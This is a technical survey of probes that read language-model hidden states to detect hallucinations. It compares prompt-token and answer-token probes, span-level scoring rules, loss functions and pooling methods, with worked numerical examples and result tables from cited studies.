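A probe that reads the last prompt token gives every sampled answer to a question the same score, which limits its AUC however well it is trained. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 20% of sampled answers wrong, and half are hard, with 80% wrong. An ideal last-prompt probe scores every answer to an easy question 0.2 and every answer to a hard one 0.8. A random wrong answer comes from a hard question 80% of the time, and a random correct answer comes from an easy question 80% of the time. The wrong answer therefore scores higher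 in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. Another 32% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If every question had a 50% error rate, every pair would tie and the AUC would be 0.5.

The limit doesn't apply in the same way when a model always chooses the most likely token. The prompt then determines the answer, so in principle the prompt's hidden states determine whether the answer will be right. Studies that grade one such answer per question can therefore report high AUCs for probes that read hidden states before the answer, but those AUCs wouldn't apply to choosing among several answers to the same question.

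Orgad and colleagues tested that harder task with a probe on the last exact answer token. They sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. This raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on all three tasks, with gains of 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model did not give the right answer more often than other answers. A probe on the last prompt token would score all 30 answers the same, so it could only pick one at random.

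### DRIFT and Prompt Embedding Probes

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a detector can learn from the question alone. The detector passes the hidden states of every question token at one intermediate layer through a small transformer with four to eight layers. A learned weighted average then combines the tokens into one vector, from which the detector estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. The detector has 4 to 30 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o labelled one generated answer per question by comparing it with the reference answer.

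A second version of the detector also reads the answer tokens. The table gives the AUC from the question alone, then from the question and answer together. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.821 / 0.890 | 0.799 / 0.838 | 0.712 / 0.779 | 0.808 / 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 / 0.940 | 0.833 / 0.884 | 0.822 / 0.871 | 0.840 / 0.877 |
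| Gemma-3-4B | 0.839 / 0.888 | 0.830 / 0.860 | 0.747 / 0.759 | 0.796 / 0.831 |

Reading only the question, this detector averages 0.81, where guessing gives 0.50. Adding the answer helps in all twelve cases and raises the average by 4.4 points, to 0.85. Most of what the detector learns is therefore about which questions the model tends to get wrong.

The question-only version also scores higher than semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 cases. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, so it takes much more computation. However, it doesn't need labelled answers, while DRIFT trains on thousands of them. The comparison with HaloScope, an earlier detector that reads hidden states, is harder to trust. On two datasets, HaloScope's reported AUCs from answer tokens are identical for Qwen and Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

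Most of the question signal is available at the last question token. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, a small neural network that reads only this token scored 0.8 points below the full transformer. A probe designed to give an early warning can therefore read only this token with little loss in performance.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested their detector on the question and only the first part of the answer, after training it on the question and the complete answer. On MMLU-Pro, where Qwen's answers include several steps of reasoning, AUC rose steadily by 4.9 points as the visible part of the answer grew from 5% to 100%. In the position map, by contrast, accuracy falls after the prompt. The results differ because each probe in the map reads only one token, while this detector keeps reading the question tokens as the answer grows. The scores on partial answers may also be slightly too low,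 because the detector was trained only on complete answers.

They mainly propose using the detector to send risky questions to a stronger model. As an illustration, they report that Qwen2.5-7B answers 85.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, rising to 91.6% when the detector sets aside the riskiest 20%. But their own data statistics give an overall accuracy of 56.7%, so these two percentages are unreliable. The AUCs support using the detector to rank questions by risk, but a builder would need to remeasure the gain in accuracy.

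Even a very good detector that reads only the question will miss some errors. Bhatnagar and colleagues write that their method detects missing knowledge but can't detect errors learned from incorrect training data or logical mistakes made during reasoning. Reasoning mistakes happen after the prompt, so a question-only detector can at best estimate how likely they are. The position map is consistent with this, since on mathematics, probes at the end of the question scored 20 to 23 points below probes at the exact answer token.

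Mrykhin and Malykh report evidence for reading early that seems stronger. In 8 of 9 combinations of Qwen3 model and dataset, their prompt embedding probe, which adds trainable vectors to the model's input, scored significantly higher at the last prompt token than a plain linear probe did near the end of the answer. They had chosen the prompt embedding probe's settings for the later position, so tuning did not favor the early one. However, the two probes differed in method as well as position.

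With both probes near the end of the answer, the trainable vectors alone raised the AUC for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA from 0.755 to 0.868. The 8-of-9 result therefore shows that a better probe can make up for an earlier position, but not that the two positions are equally informative.

### Why both the question and the answer carry signal

Luo and colleagues propose that probes pick up two kinds of evidence. Question-anchored evidence depends on information that flows from the question to the answer, while answer-anchored evidence is in the answer itself. They studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets.

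They first measured how much the probe's loss depends on attention to the important words in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the results formed two clusters, one of answers for which this attention hardly mattered to the probe and one of answers for which it mattered a good deal.

In the next experiment, Luo and colleagues took a probe at layer k, zeroed the attention from later tokens to these question words in layers 1 to k, and ran the probe again. If its prediction flipped between "correct" and "hallucinated", they classed the answer as question-anchored, and otherwise as answer-anchored. The probe's probabilities shifted substantially in the first group and barely changed in the second, whichever layer they probed. Blocking randomly chosen question words had much smaller effects, so the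 result depends on which words are blocked.

The groups are defined by how they react to this experiment, so some difference between them is guaranteed, and the experiment can't establish that there are two kinds of evidence. Two further tests are a better check because they apply a new change to the existing groups.

The first of these, token patching, replaces the subject of a question with that of another question. In the South Carolina example, the question might now ask for the capital of Ohio while the answer remains "Columbia", which is now wrong. Luo and colleagues used only answers that had been correct, so a probe that tracks the link between question and answer should change its prediction. Predictions changed far more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In both groups, replacing random question words changed fewer predictions than replacing the subject.

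In the other test, the model received the answer without the question. The probe's probabilities changed substantially for question-anchored answers but barely changed for answer-anchored ones, so its predictions for the second group depended only on the answer's text.

Question-anchored answers are also correct more often than answer-anchored ones, and they tend to concern better-known people and places. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the question-to-answer route when it has stored the relevant fact, and more on the answer's own text when it hasn't.

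This would explain the position map well. Just after the prompt, a probe can detect whether the question has brought up a stored fact, but there is no answer text to evaluate yet. Both kinds of evidence are available at the exact answer token, which would make it the best single position. This explanation also implies that last-prompt probes should do relatively worse on questions about obscure subjects. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, because they probed the token before the answer, the last answer token and the final token, but not the last prompt token.

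Their results at the token before the answer are hard to fit into this account. They report the same split into two groups there, even though the model hasn't written the answer yet. If a verdict at that position doesn't depend on the question words, it can't come from the answer either. It might come from the wording that leads up to the answer, or the probe might have a default verdict.

A default verdict could also explain much of the rest. Suppose a probe tends to output "hallucinated" whenever the link to the question is missing. Blocking attention would then flip its verdict only for answers it had labelled correct. Those answers would count as question-anchored, and they would indeed be more accurate and concern more familiar subjects. Answers already labelled hallucinated would keep that verdict in all three tests. Repeating the tests separately for each initial verdict would show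 how much of the split remains.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each group and weighted the two scores using a third probe's estimate of which group an answer belongs to. Across Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on the four datasets, this raised AUC by an average of 3.3 points over a single probe at the exact answer token. When ordinary probes replaced the two specialised ones, the gain was only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement came from treating the groups differently. This suggests that the split isn't only a by-product of the verdicts.

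## Reading names, dates and citations token by token in long text

Long text needs a separate score for each detail, because one response often mixes true and invented details. Suppose a model writes: "Ada Lovelace, the daughter of Lord Byron, was born in 1823 in London. In 1843 she published a translation of a paper by Luigi Menabrea." Only the birth year is wrong. A probe that reads the final full stop gives one score for the whole passage, so even a perfect probe could only indicate an error somewhere in it.

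Labels for whole responses also become less useful for training as the text gets longer. If a response contains 20 details and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 88% of responses will contain at least one error and so get the same label. Fujikawa and Sato's experiments on long answers had this problem, and detectors that read one fixed position did poorly in them.

Short answers take much less work to label than long text, so Obeso and colleagues tested whether probes trained on short answers would work on long text. On LongFact, these probes scored about 10 AUC points lower than probes trained on long text. When tested on short answers, the long-text probes trailed the short-answer probes by less than five points. Part of the 10-point gap is probably due to the number of labels, because the study measured training set size in texts, and a long text contains many labelled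 entities while a short answer contains one. But the gap stayed about the same however many short answers were added.

### Which token of an entity to score

Obeso and colleagues label entities instead of whole claims because an entity has an exact position in the text. Fact-checking systems usually rewrite claims as standalone sentences, which loses track of the original tokens. In long responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the median entity span is five tokens long and 90% of spans have 13 tokens or fewer. Spans range from "1948" to a full journal reference with volume and page numbers. Some are whole phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", which may be false even if the person and the academy are both real.

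A builder can score a span by taking the first, last, mean or highest of its token scores. The table applies these rules to two possible spans from the Lovelace passage, using invented scores of 0.45 for "18", 0.90 for "23", 0.30 for "in" and 0.20 for "London".

| Rule | "1823" | "1823 in London" |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Last token | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.68 | 0.46 |
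| Highest token (span-max) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first token, "18", comes before the error. The last token has access to the whole span, but in the longer span it belongs to a correct detail. The mean includes the wrong digits but dilutes them with correct tokens. Span-max finds the error wherever it is in either span.

Span-max is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer span, because each extra token is another chance for a high score by accident. Suppose each token of a correct entity has an independent 2% chance of scoring above the alarm threshold. A five-token entity then causes a false alarm 9.6% of the time, and a 13-token entity 23% of the time. Scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real increase should be smaller.

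This length effect could also make a detector look better than it is. Obeso and colleagues found that the longest spans often come from errors that their labelling system couldn't attribute to one entity. If long spans are more often hallucinated, a rule that gives them higher scores gains some AUC from length alone. Computing the AUC separately for spans of similar length would show how large this gain is.

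### The span-max loss

Obeso and colleagues copy each entity's label to all its tokens and give background tokens, the ones outside any annotated span, the label 0. On its own, this would train the probe to score the correct and incorrect parts of a date equally high. They therefore combine a loss on single tokens with a loss on the highest score in each span:

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ CE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

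CE is the cross-entropy loss, y is a label and p is a probe score. The first sum runs over all tokens i in the text and the second over the annotated spans s. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for background tokens. During training, ω increases from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from the first term to the second.

For example, a three-token span, "in 1823", might have scores of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.90. The table gives the loss for each possible label, "hallucinated" or "supported".

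| | Score | Loss if hallucinated | Loss if supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| "18" | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "23" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Token term (sum × 10) | | 25.1 | 31.2 |
| Span-max term | | 0.11 | 2.30 |

For the hallucinated span, the total loss is 25.1 when ω is 0, 12.6 when ω is 0.5 and 0.11 when ω is 1. The span-max term is small because the probe has found the error, but the token term is large because the probe gives low scores to "in" and "18".

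The two terms also push on different tokens. Cross-entropy pushes up the score of a token labelled 1 in proportion to 1 − p, so the token term pushes eight times harder on "in" than on "23", although "in" has nothing to do with the error. Correct dates also contain "in" and push its score back down, so the probe should settle on an intermediate score for it. The span-max term pushes up only "23". If the entity is supported, this term pushes down whichever token scores highest, so eventually all its tokens must score low.

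Starting training with the span-max term alone would be risky. An untrained probe might score "in" at 0.51 and the digits at 0.50, and all the training signal from that span would then go to "in". The token term avoids this by giving every token a signal until the scores become informative.

The tenfold weight on entity tokens stops background tokens from dominating the loss. In a 500-token response with 20 entities of five tokens each, entity tokens make up 20% of the text but get 71% of the total weight. Obeso and colleagues also use this weighting because their labelling system misses about one planted error in five. If a missed error falls outside every annotated span, its tokens are labelled 0, and their low weight limits the penalty for scoring them high.

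When ω reaches 1, background tokens drop out of the loss, because the second sum covers only annotated spans. From then on, only the probe's earlier training keeps their scores low. The paper doesn't discuss this effect, but a builder who wants to use the probe on every token could stop ω short of 1, or at least check whether background scores rise late in training.

Liang and Wang use a softer version of the same idea, combining the tokens in a span with softmax weights so that high-scoring tokens count most but every token still receives some training signal. If the softmax is applied to the totals before the sigmoid, "in 1823" gets a span score of 0.87, compared with a mean of 0.52 and a maximum of 0.90. Liang and Wang also penalize high scores on too many tokens.

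### Evidence on first, last, mean and maximum

Comparisons of the four rules on the same entity spans are hard to find. Obeso and colleagues use span-max for training and scoring, and don't report results for the first token, last token or mean.

When Liang and Wang removed their span loss, AUC fell by 1.3 points and recall at a 10% false positive rate fell by 17.1 points. So training on spans as well as tokens seems to help most when false alarms must be rare. But the test did not vary which token the probe reads, and the AUC figures are doubtful because they are identical to the accuracy figures.

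*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) groups hallucinated tokens by their position in the span, with all first tokens in one group, all second tokens in another, and so on. As its title states, the first tokens differ from the ones that follow. But only longer spans have later tokens, so the groups also contain different sets of spans. A fair comparison would use first and last tokens from the same spans.

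In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on long text from models of up to 405 billion parameters. It performed about as well as methods that draw many samples from the model, with up to 100 times less computation. This is good evidence that hidden states carry information about factuality in long text, but it doesn't show which token of a date to read.

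The best indirect evidence comes from short answers. Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked better on the last token of the exact answer than on the first. The same should hold for most names and dates in long text, since their first token also often comes before the error. It is less clear whether span-max beats the last token, but span-max should help most with long spans, where the error can be anywhere.

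CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, point out that the signal of a hallucination could also appear before the first wrong token, or only later, once the model has processed what it wrote. A rule limited to the wrong span would miss it in either case.

Settling the question would take little computing, because all four rules can use the same saved hidden states, but the builder would need to train a separate probe for each rule. Span-max training requires only one high score per span, so a probe trained that way would make the mean look worse than it is.

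### Results on long text

Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 labelled texts and tested them on responses to 1,000 LongFact prompts. They scored each annotated entity with span-max, reading activations from layer 30 of the 32-layer model. The training data did not include HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH (mathematics problems). The table gives AUCs, with the best of three uncertainty measures (perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy) as the baseline.

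| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, baseline | Linear | LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B, baseline | Linear | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long text, the linear probe beats the best baseline by 9 to 23 points. At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact, it finds 59% of hallucinated entities for the smaller model and 65% for the larger one, while no baseline finds more than 39%. The probe does as well on HealthBench as on the kind of text it was trained on.

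On short answers, however, the 8B model's linear probe does worse than plain entropy on TriviaQA and worse than semantic entropy on MATH. The TriviaQA test includes only questions that the model answered correctly in all five tries or wrongly in all five. This makes the test easier than it looks, because a probe could do well by recognising the question.

Obeso and colleagues computed semantic entropy for each entity from ten continuations of the text just before it, so the score doesn't depend on what the model then wrote. Its AUC on LongFact was 0.72 for the 8B model. This is only a hint that reading activations before the entity is too early, because a trained probe at the same position might do much better than semantic entropy.

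The LoRA probe adds about four points on long text, but the default version made the model's ordinary answers worse. With GPT-4.1 as judge, they beat the original model's answers only 34.4% of the time. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities raised this to 52.8% and lowered the LongFact AUC by less than half a point, so there seems little reason to use the default.

Accuracy was broadly similar for common entity types, such as dates, people and organisations. The software that sorted the entities has no category for citations, so this analysis doesn't show whether accuracy is lower for them.

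Small differences in the results are weak evidence because the labels may contain errors. Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 responses with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model than the Claude 4 Sonnet they normally used, and their probes' AUCs rose by about one point. The results therefore probably don't depend on which model did the labelling. However, two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so the similar AUCs don't establish that the labels are correct.

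### False alarms outside the annotated entities

The LongFact AUC covers only tokens inside annotated entities. In the Lovelace passage, "daughter" and "published" are outside those entities, so a probe score of 0.95 on either word wouldn't change the AUC. A live system has no annotations to exclude such words, so a user would see them highlighted as errors.

Background tokens are so common that even a low error rate matters. If a response has 400 background tokens, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the average response has four false alarms and 98% of responses have at least one. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster on neighbouring tokens, so fewer responses would be affected, but the average would still be four.

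*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports how often hallucinations occur in RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses based on source documents, with 2.3 million tokens and 13,277 hallucinated spans. After a correct token, the next token is hallucinated only 0.6% of the time, so about six hallucinated spans begin per 1,000 such positions. A detector that caught all six but raised false alarms at 1% of the other positions would raise about ten false alarms, and only 38% of its alarms would be right. Errors are probably more frequent in the responses of Obeso and colleagues, whose prompts ask for as many specific details as possible.

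Once a hallucinated span has begun, the next token also belongs to it 90% of the time, so a builder could require two high scores in a row before raising an alarm. This rule would miss the 10.5% of spans in RAGTruth that have only one token. It would suit a probe trained with span-max even less, because that training requires only one high-scoring token per span. The rule would also miss the error in the made-up scores for "1823".

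CH-Wang and colleagues used a measure that counts false alarms outside the annotated spans. They joined neighbouring flagged tokens into predicted spans. Precision is the average share of each predicted span that lies inside annotated spans, and recall is the average share of each annotated span that the predictions cover. Suppose "1823" is the only annotated error and the probe flags "23" and, elsewhere, "published". Only the first prediction lies inside the annotated span, so precision is 50%. The probe covers one of the two tokens in "1823", so recall is also 50%.

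The next table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for responses from Llama-2-13b. In each task, an error is anything the supplied text doesn't support.

| | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe on each token, best layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Human expert | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

These scores look much worse than an AUC of 0.85, and on dialogue the probe barely beats guessing. But the human expert also scores low on two of the tasks, partly because people disagree about where a hallucinated span begins and ends. The probe is close to the expert on restaurant descriptions and better than the expert on summaries, so the low scores don't mean it is useless.

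A live system has no annotated spans to rely on, so the simplest approach is to act on any token that scores above a threshold. Obeso and colleagues tested this with LoRA probes on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model and replied that it didn't know. For Llama-3.3-70B, this cut wrong answers per 1,000 questions from about 549 to 95, a drop of 83%, but it also cut correct answers from about 212 to 96, a drop of 55%. Obeso and colleagues consider this too large a loss for practical use. Alarms on background tokens could also stop the model, but the results don't show how many correct answers were lost that way.

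*Features as Rewards* finds entities before scoring them. One probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, which would join "18" and "23" into one span. A second probe then scores the complete entity. This should prevent most alarms on words like "published", but the second probe never scores an entity that the first one misses. The system also has to wait for an entity to end before scoring it.

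### Scores for unfinished statements

Probes can also give confident scores to text that doesn't yet state anything. "Ada Lovelace was born in" is neither true nor false, so a high score there can't indicate whether a fact is correct. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that common probes confidently label tokens in such unfinished statements, including "the", "city" and "of" at the start of a sentence about a city's location.

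One study tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on simple statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, and some used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The researchers trained several probes on the last token of each statement. They tested each probe first on the last token alone, and then on all the tokens, where the highest-scoring token decided the label. Accuracy was substantially lower when they used all the tokens.

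The fall is not surprising, since these probes were never trained on early tokens. It doesn't show that probing the last token is a bad choice. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad seem to go too far when they call reliance on it a flawed assumption, because in these short statements an ordinary three-class classifier did about as well on the last token as their own method. The result matters more for anyone who plans to train a probe on final tokens and then run it on every token of a long response.

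Their method, sAwMIL, corrects the problem in training. It splits each statement into a part that can't yet be true or false, such as "The city of Riga is in", and the part that completes it, "Latvia". It first fits a classifier to whole statements, then labels high-scoring tokens in the second part positive and all other tokens negative. It trains a final classifier on these labels. The final classifier remained accurate when all the tokens counted. Splitting the statements is easy here because they follow fixed templates, but it would be much harder in a biography.

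Obeso and colleagues' token term has a similar effect in free text because it trains the probe to give low scores to background tokens such as "was born". It doesn't help with correct tokens inside a hallucinated entity, such as the "18" in "1823", which are still labeled 1.

A high score at "18" could still help predict that the model is about to guess. To test this, a builder could stop the model at "18", sample 30 continuations and compare the probe's score with the share of wrong years. If the two agree across many entities, the early score is a sound basis for stopping the model before it writes the error, though still a poor one for highlighting "18" as false.

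## Pooling many tokens into one score

A system that decides whether to show, check or rewrite a whole response needs one score for it, even if the probe scores every token. The pooling rule affects which errors the detector misses and which correct responses it flags.

### The pooling rules

Let p(1) to p(T) be the probe's scores for the T tokens of a response. Score pooling combines them in one of three ways:

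- mean: (p(1) + … + p(T)) / T
- maximum: the highest p(t)
- top-k: the mean of the k highest scores

Top-k pooling is the same as the maximum when k is 1 and the same as the mean when k is T.

Attention pooling combines hidden states before scoring. It learns a second vector, q, which sets how much each token counts:

a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σₛ exp(q·h(s))

p = sigmoid(w·Σₜ a(t)h(t) + b)

If q is zero, every token has weight 1/T and the probe scores the mean hidden state. If q is a large multiple of w, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest w·h(t), so the pooled score is close to the maximum token score. Training can also produce a q unrelated to w, such as one that gives weight to names and digits whether they are right or wrong.

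Feature-wise max pooling computes D learned features for each token, takes the highest value of each feature over the response, and scores the resulting list:

u_j(t) = max(0, W_j·h(t))

v_j = highest u_j(t) over all tokens t

p = sigmoid(w₁v₁ + … + w_D v_D)

Feature-wise max pooling takes each feature's highest value across all tokens, so different features can peak at different tokens. Suppose one feature responds to obscure subjects, another responds to exact dates, and the final step adds their highest values. If a response contains an obscure name (feature values 0.9 and 0.1) and an exact date (0.1 and 0.9), it scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, although neither token totals more than 1.0. A response with the same name and no date scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Taking the highest token total instead would give both responses 1.0.

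The score pooling rules also give conflicting results. The table compares three eight-token responses. In the first, the fourth token is a false year, and the token scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.92, 0.30, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.05. The other two responses are correct. One scores 0.25 on every token, and the other scores 0.05 on seven tokens and, by chance, 0.95 on one in the middle.

| Rule | False year | Correct, 0.25 throughout | Correct, one chance spike |
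|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Top-2 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The mean ranks the evenly scored correct response above the one with the false year, because seven ordinary tokens dilute the year's high score. The maximum ranks those two correctly but puts the response with the chance spike first. Only top-2 ranks the false response first, and its margin depends on the token after the year also scoring fairly high. If that token had scored 0.05, the false response's top-2 score would be 0.51, barely above the 0.50 for the response with the spike.

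### How length changes the errors

Taking the maximum over a whole response makes false alarms grow with length for the same reason as span-max, but the effect is larger because responses are much longer than entities. Suppose each token in a correct response has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold. If token scores were independent, the detector would flag a correct response of T tokens with probability 1 − 0.999^T, which is 5% for 50 tokens and 39% for 500. Keeping the rate at 5% for 500 tokens would require a higher threshold, one that only about 0.01% of tokens in correct responses exceed, and the detector would then miss more errors.

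As with entity spans, correlation between token scores usually makes the problem smaller. If false alarms always came in runs of five tokens, a 500-token response would average 0.1 runs instead of 0.5 separate alarms, and the detector would flag about 10% of such responses. False alarms may also concentrate on certain topics. If each token had a 1% chance of a false alarm in one response in ten and no chance in the rest, the detector would flag almost every long response in that tenth, again about 10% overall. A builder therefore can't work out from the rate per token how many responses the detector will flag, and the only safe course is to measure the rate per response on correct responses of realistic length.

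The mean has the opposite weakness, because one high-scoring token barely changes it in a long response. Raising one token's score from 0.10 to 0.92 adds 0.10 to the mean of eight tokens but less than 0.002 to the mean of 500. Small differences in topic or style could easily hide a change that small.

Top-k pooling behaves differently when k is fixed than when it scales with response length. If k is fixed at 5, a false year has a fifth of the weight in a response of any length, but longer responses are still more likely to contain tokens that get high scores by chance. If k is 10% of the tokens, the score for a 500-token response is the average of the 50 highest token scores, so a single false year has little effect.

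### Top-k training in HaMI

HaMI, a detector that Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) introduced in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, uses top-k pooling for both training and scoring. It relies on multiple instance learning, in which each label belongs to a "bag" of items. Here each response is a bag of tokens. A hallucinated response contains at least one hallucinated token and a correct response contains none, but the individual tokens have no labels.

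HaMI scores every token with a small network and keeps the k highest scores. Training raises these scores if the response is hallucinated and lowers them if it is correct. The selected tokens are the most likely to contain the error in a hallucinated response, while in a correct one they are the most likely to cause a false alarm if the highest token score is used as the response's score. The selection changes as the network improves, and the builder doesn't have to choose a token position.

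Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's sAwMIL method is also a form of multiple instance learning, but it selects tokens only once, before training the final classifier.

HaMI's loss has a second term that favours similar scores on neighbouring tokens. Niu and colleagues justify it on the grounds that each token a model writes depends on those before it. The term should suppress chance spikes, but it could also weaken the detection of one-token errors. For example, if "1823" is split into "18" and "23" and only "23" is wrong, a good probe should give the two tokens very different scores.

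One version of HaMI also uses the agreement between sampled answers. It groups several answers to the same question by meaning and computes P, the share in the same group as the answer being scored. It then multiplies every hidden state by 1 + λP before scoring. Fujikawa and Sato analysed this version with λ = 1 and five samples per question. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, P averaged 0.93 for correct answers and 0.45 for hallucinated ones. They estimate that the scaling lowered the total before the sigmoid by an average of 17.8 for correct answers and 7.1 for hallucinated ones, which moves the two groups apart.

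They also prove a condition under which this increases the average margin. The margin is the total before the sigmoid, with its sign reversed for correct answers, so a larger margin means a more confident right verdict. Here, the condition is that the ratio of correct to hallucinated answers exceeds 7.1/17.8, or 0.40. The actual ratio was 3.26, and the corresponding condition held for every model and question set they checked. AUC doesn't depend on the class ratio, so it is enough for correct answers to generally fall further than hallucinated ones. A simpler explanation that also fits the results is that the weighting adds a second good detector to HaMI, since P alone reached an AUC of 0.883 on this set.

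### Feature-wise max and mean pooling on short answers

Fujikawa and Sato provide the most controlled comparison of pooling rules. They used the same three models and four question sets as in their layer sweep, training on one answer per question (from up to 4,000 questions) and testing on five answers per question. The average answer length ranged from 6 to 35 tokens across the test sets. Mean pooling and feature-wise max pooling had the same 256 learned features, training settings, tuning budget and layer search, so only the pooling rule differed. The other detectors had different classifiers and training settings.

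The table gives the average AUC over the four question sets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| HaMI | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| HaMI with weighting by answer consistency | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Mean pooling | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Feature-wise max pooling | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

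Feature-wise max pooling beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by 0.7 to 2.7 AUC points. The average lead was 2.0, 1.5 and 2.1 points for the three models. Across retraining runs, the standard error of each method's AUC was about 0.1 points or less. These errors don't include variation from the choice of test questions, so the smallest gaps are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all twelve combinations.

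HaMI without the consistency weighting scored below mean pooling in 11 of the 12 combinations. If dilution were the main problem in short answers, top-k pooling should have done better than the mean. HaMI may have scored lower because it averaged the top 10% of tokens, which is only a few tokens in answers this short. Reducing each token to a single number before pooling may also have lowered its scores.

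A test with different numbers of features supports the second reason. With one feature, feature-wise max pooling is almost the same as taking the highest token score. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC was 0.833 with one feature, 0.912 with eight and 0.924 with 256. On the other three question sets, increasing from one feature to 256 raised AUC by 3.8 to 7.3 points. Mean pooling also improved on TriviaQA, from 0.770 to 0.896. Keeping many features until after pooling therefore seems to matter more than the choice between mean and maximum, at least for this model.

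On BioASQ with the 70B model, feature-wise max pooling scored 0.884, behind the last-token probe at 0.888 and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier at 0.900. HaMI with consistency weighting did better than max pooling on average for the 8B model, though it needs several sampled answers to each question.

All these scores may be somewhat higher than a deployed detector would achieve. GPT-5 mini compared each answer with a reference, then re-judged the ones it had marked as hallucinated using only its own knowledge. Fujikawa and Sato discarded an answer if the second verdict was "correct". This removed 18–25% of answers on SQuAD, many of them probably borderline cases that a deployed detector would still have to score.

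### Why the learned features must come first

The result mostly reverses when the maximum is taken before the learned features are computed. Fujikawa and Sato also took the maximum of each raw hidden-state value across tokens, then passed the pooled vector to the same small network. Max pooling scored below mean pooling in nine of the twelve combinations. The three exceptions were all on Mistral-Nemo, where max pooling led by at most 0.4 points. Computing the features first raised the AUC of max pooling by 0.7 to 5.7 points but changed that of mean pooling by at most 0.2.

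A single number in a hidden state usually means little without the others, so taking the maximum of each number separately across tokens can lose the combination that matters. Suppose the useful feature is the first number minus the second. Response A has tokens (3, 1) and (2, 2), which give feature values of 2 and 0. Response B has tokens (3, 2) and (3, 2), which both give 1. Max pooling produces (3, 2) for both responses, so a probe applied to the pooled vector can't distinguish them.

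| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw maximum, then feature | (3, 2) gives 1 | (3, 2) gives 1 |
| Feature, then maximum | 2 and 0 give 2 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Raw mean, then feature | (2.5, 1.5) gives 1 | (3, 2) gives 1 |
| Feature, then mean | 2 and 0 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

Response A contains a token with a strong feature, but the raw maximum hides it by combining the 3 from one token with the 2 from another, producing a vector that matches neither token. The order doesn't matter for the mean here, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. In the real detector, setting negative feature values to zero breaks this equality, but the tiny changes in AUC suggest that the effect is small.

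### The sparse-evidence argument

Fujikawa and Sato also give a theoretical argument for feature-wise max pooling. It concerns the gradient, which sets how far each training example moves the detector's weights. For a small training step of size η on one response, the margin m grows by about

η · ‖∇z‖² / (1 + e^m)

where z is the total before the sigmoid and ‖∇z‖ is the length of its gradient. A longer gradient therefore separates the response from the threshold faster.

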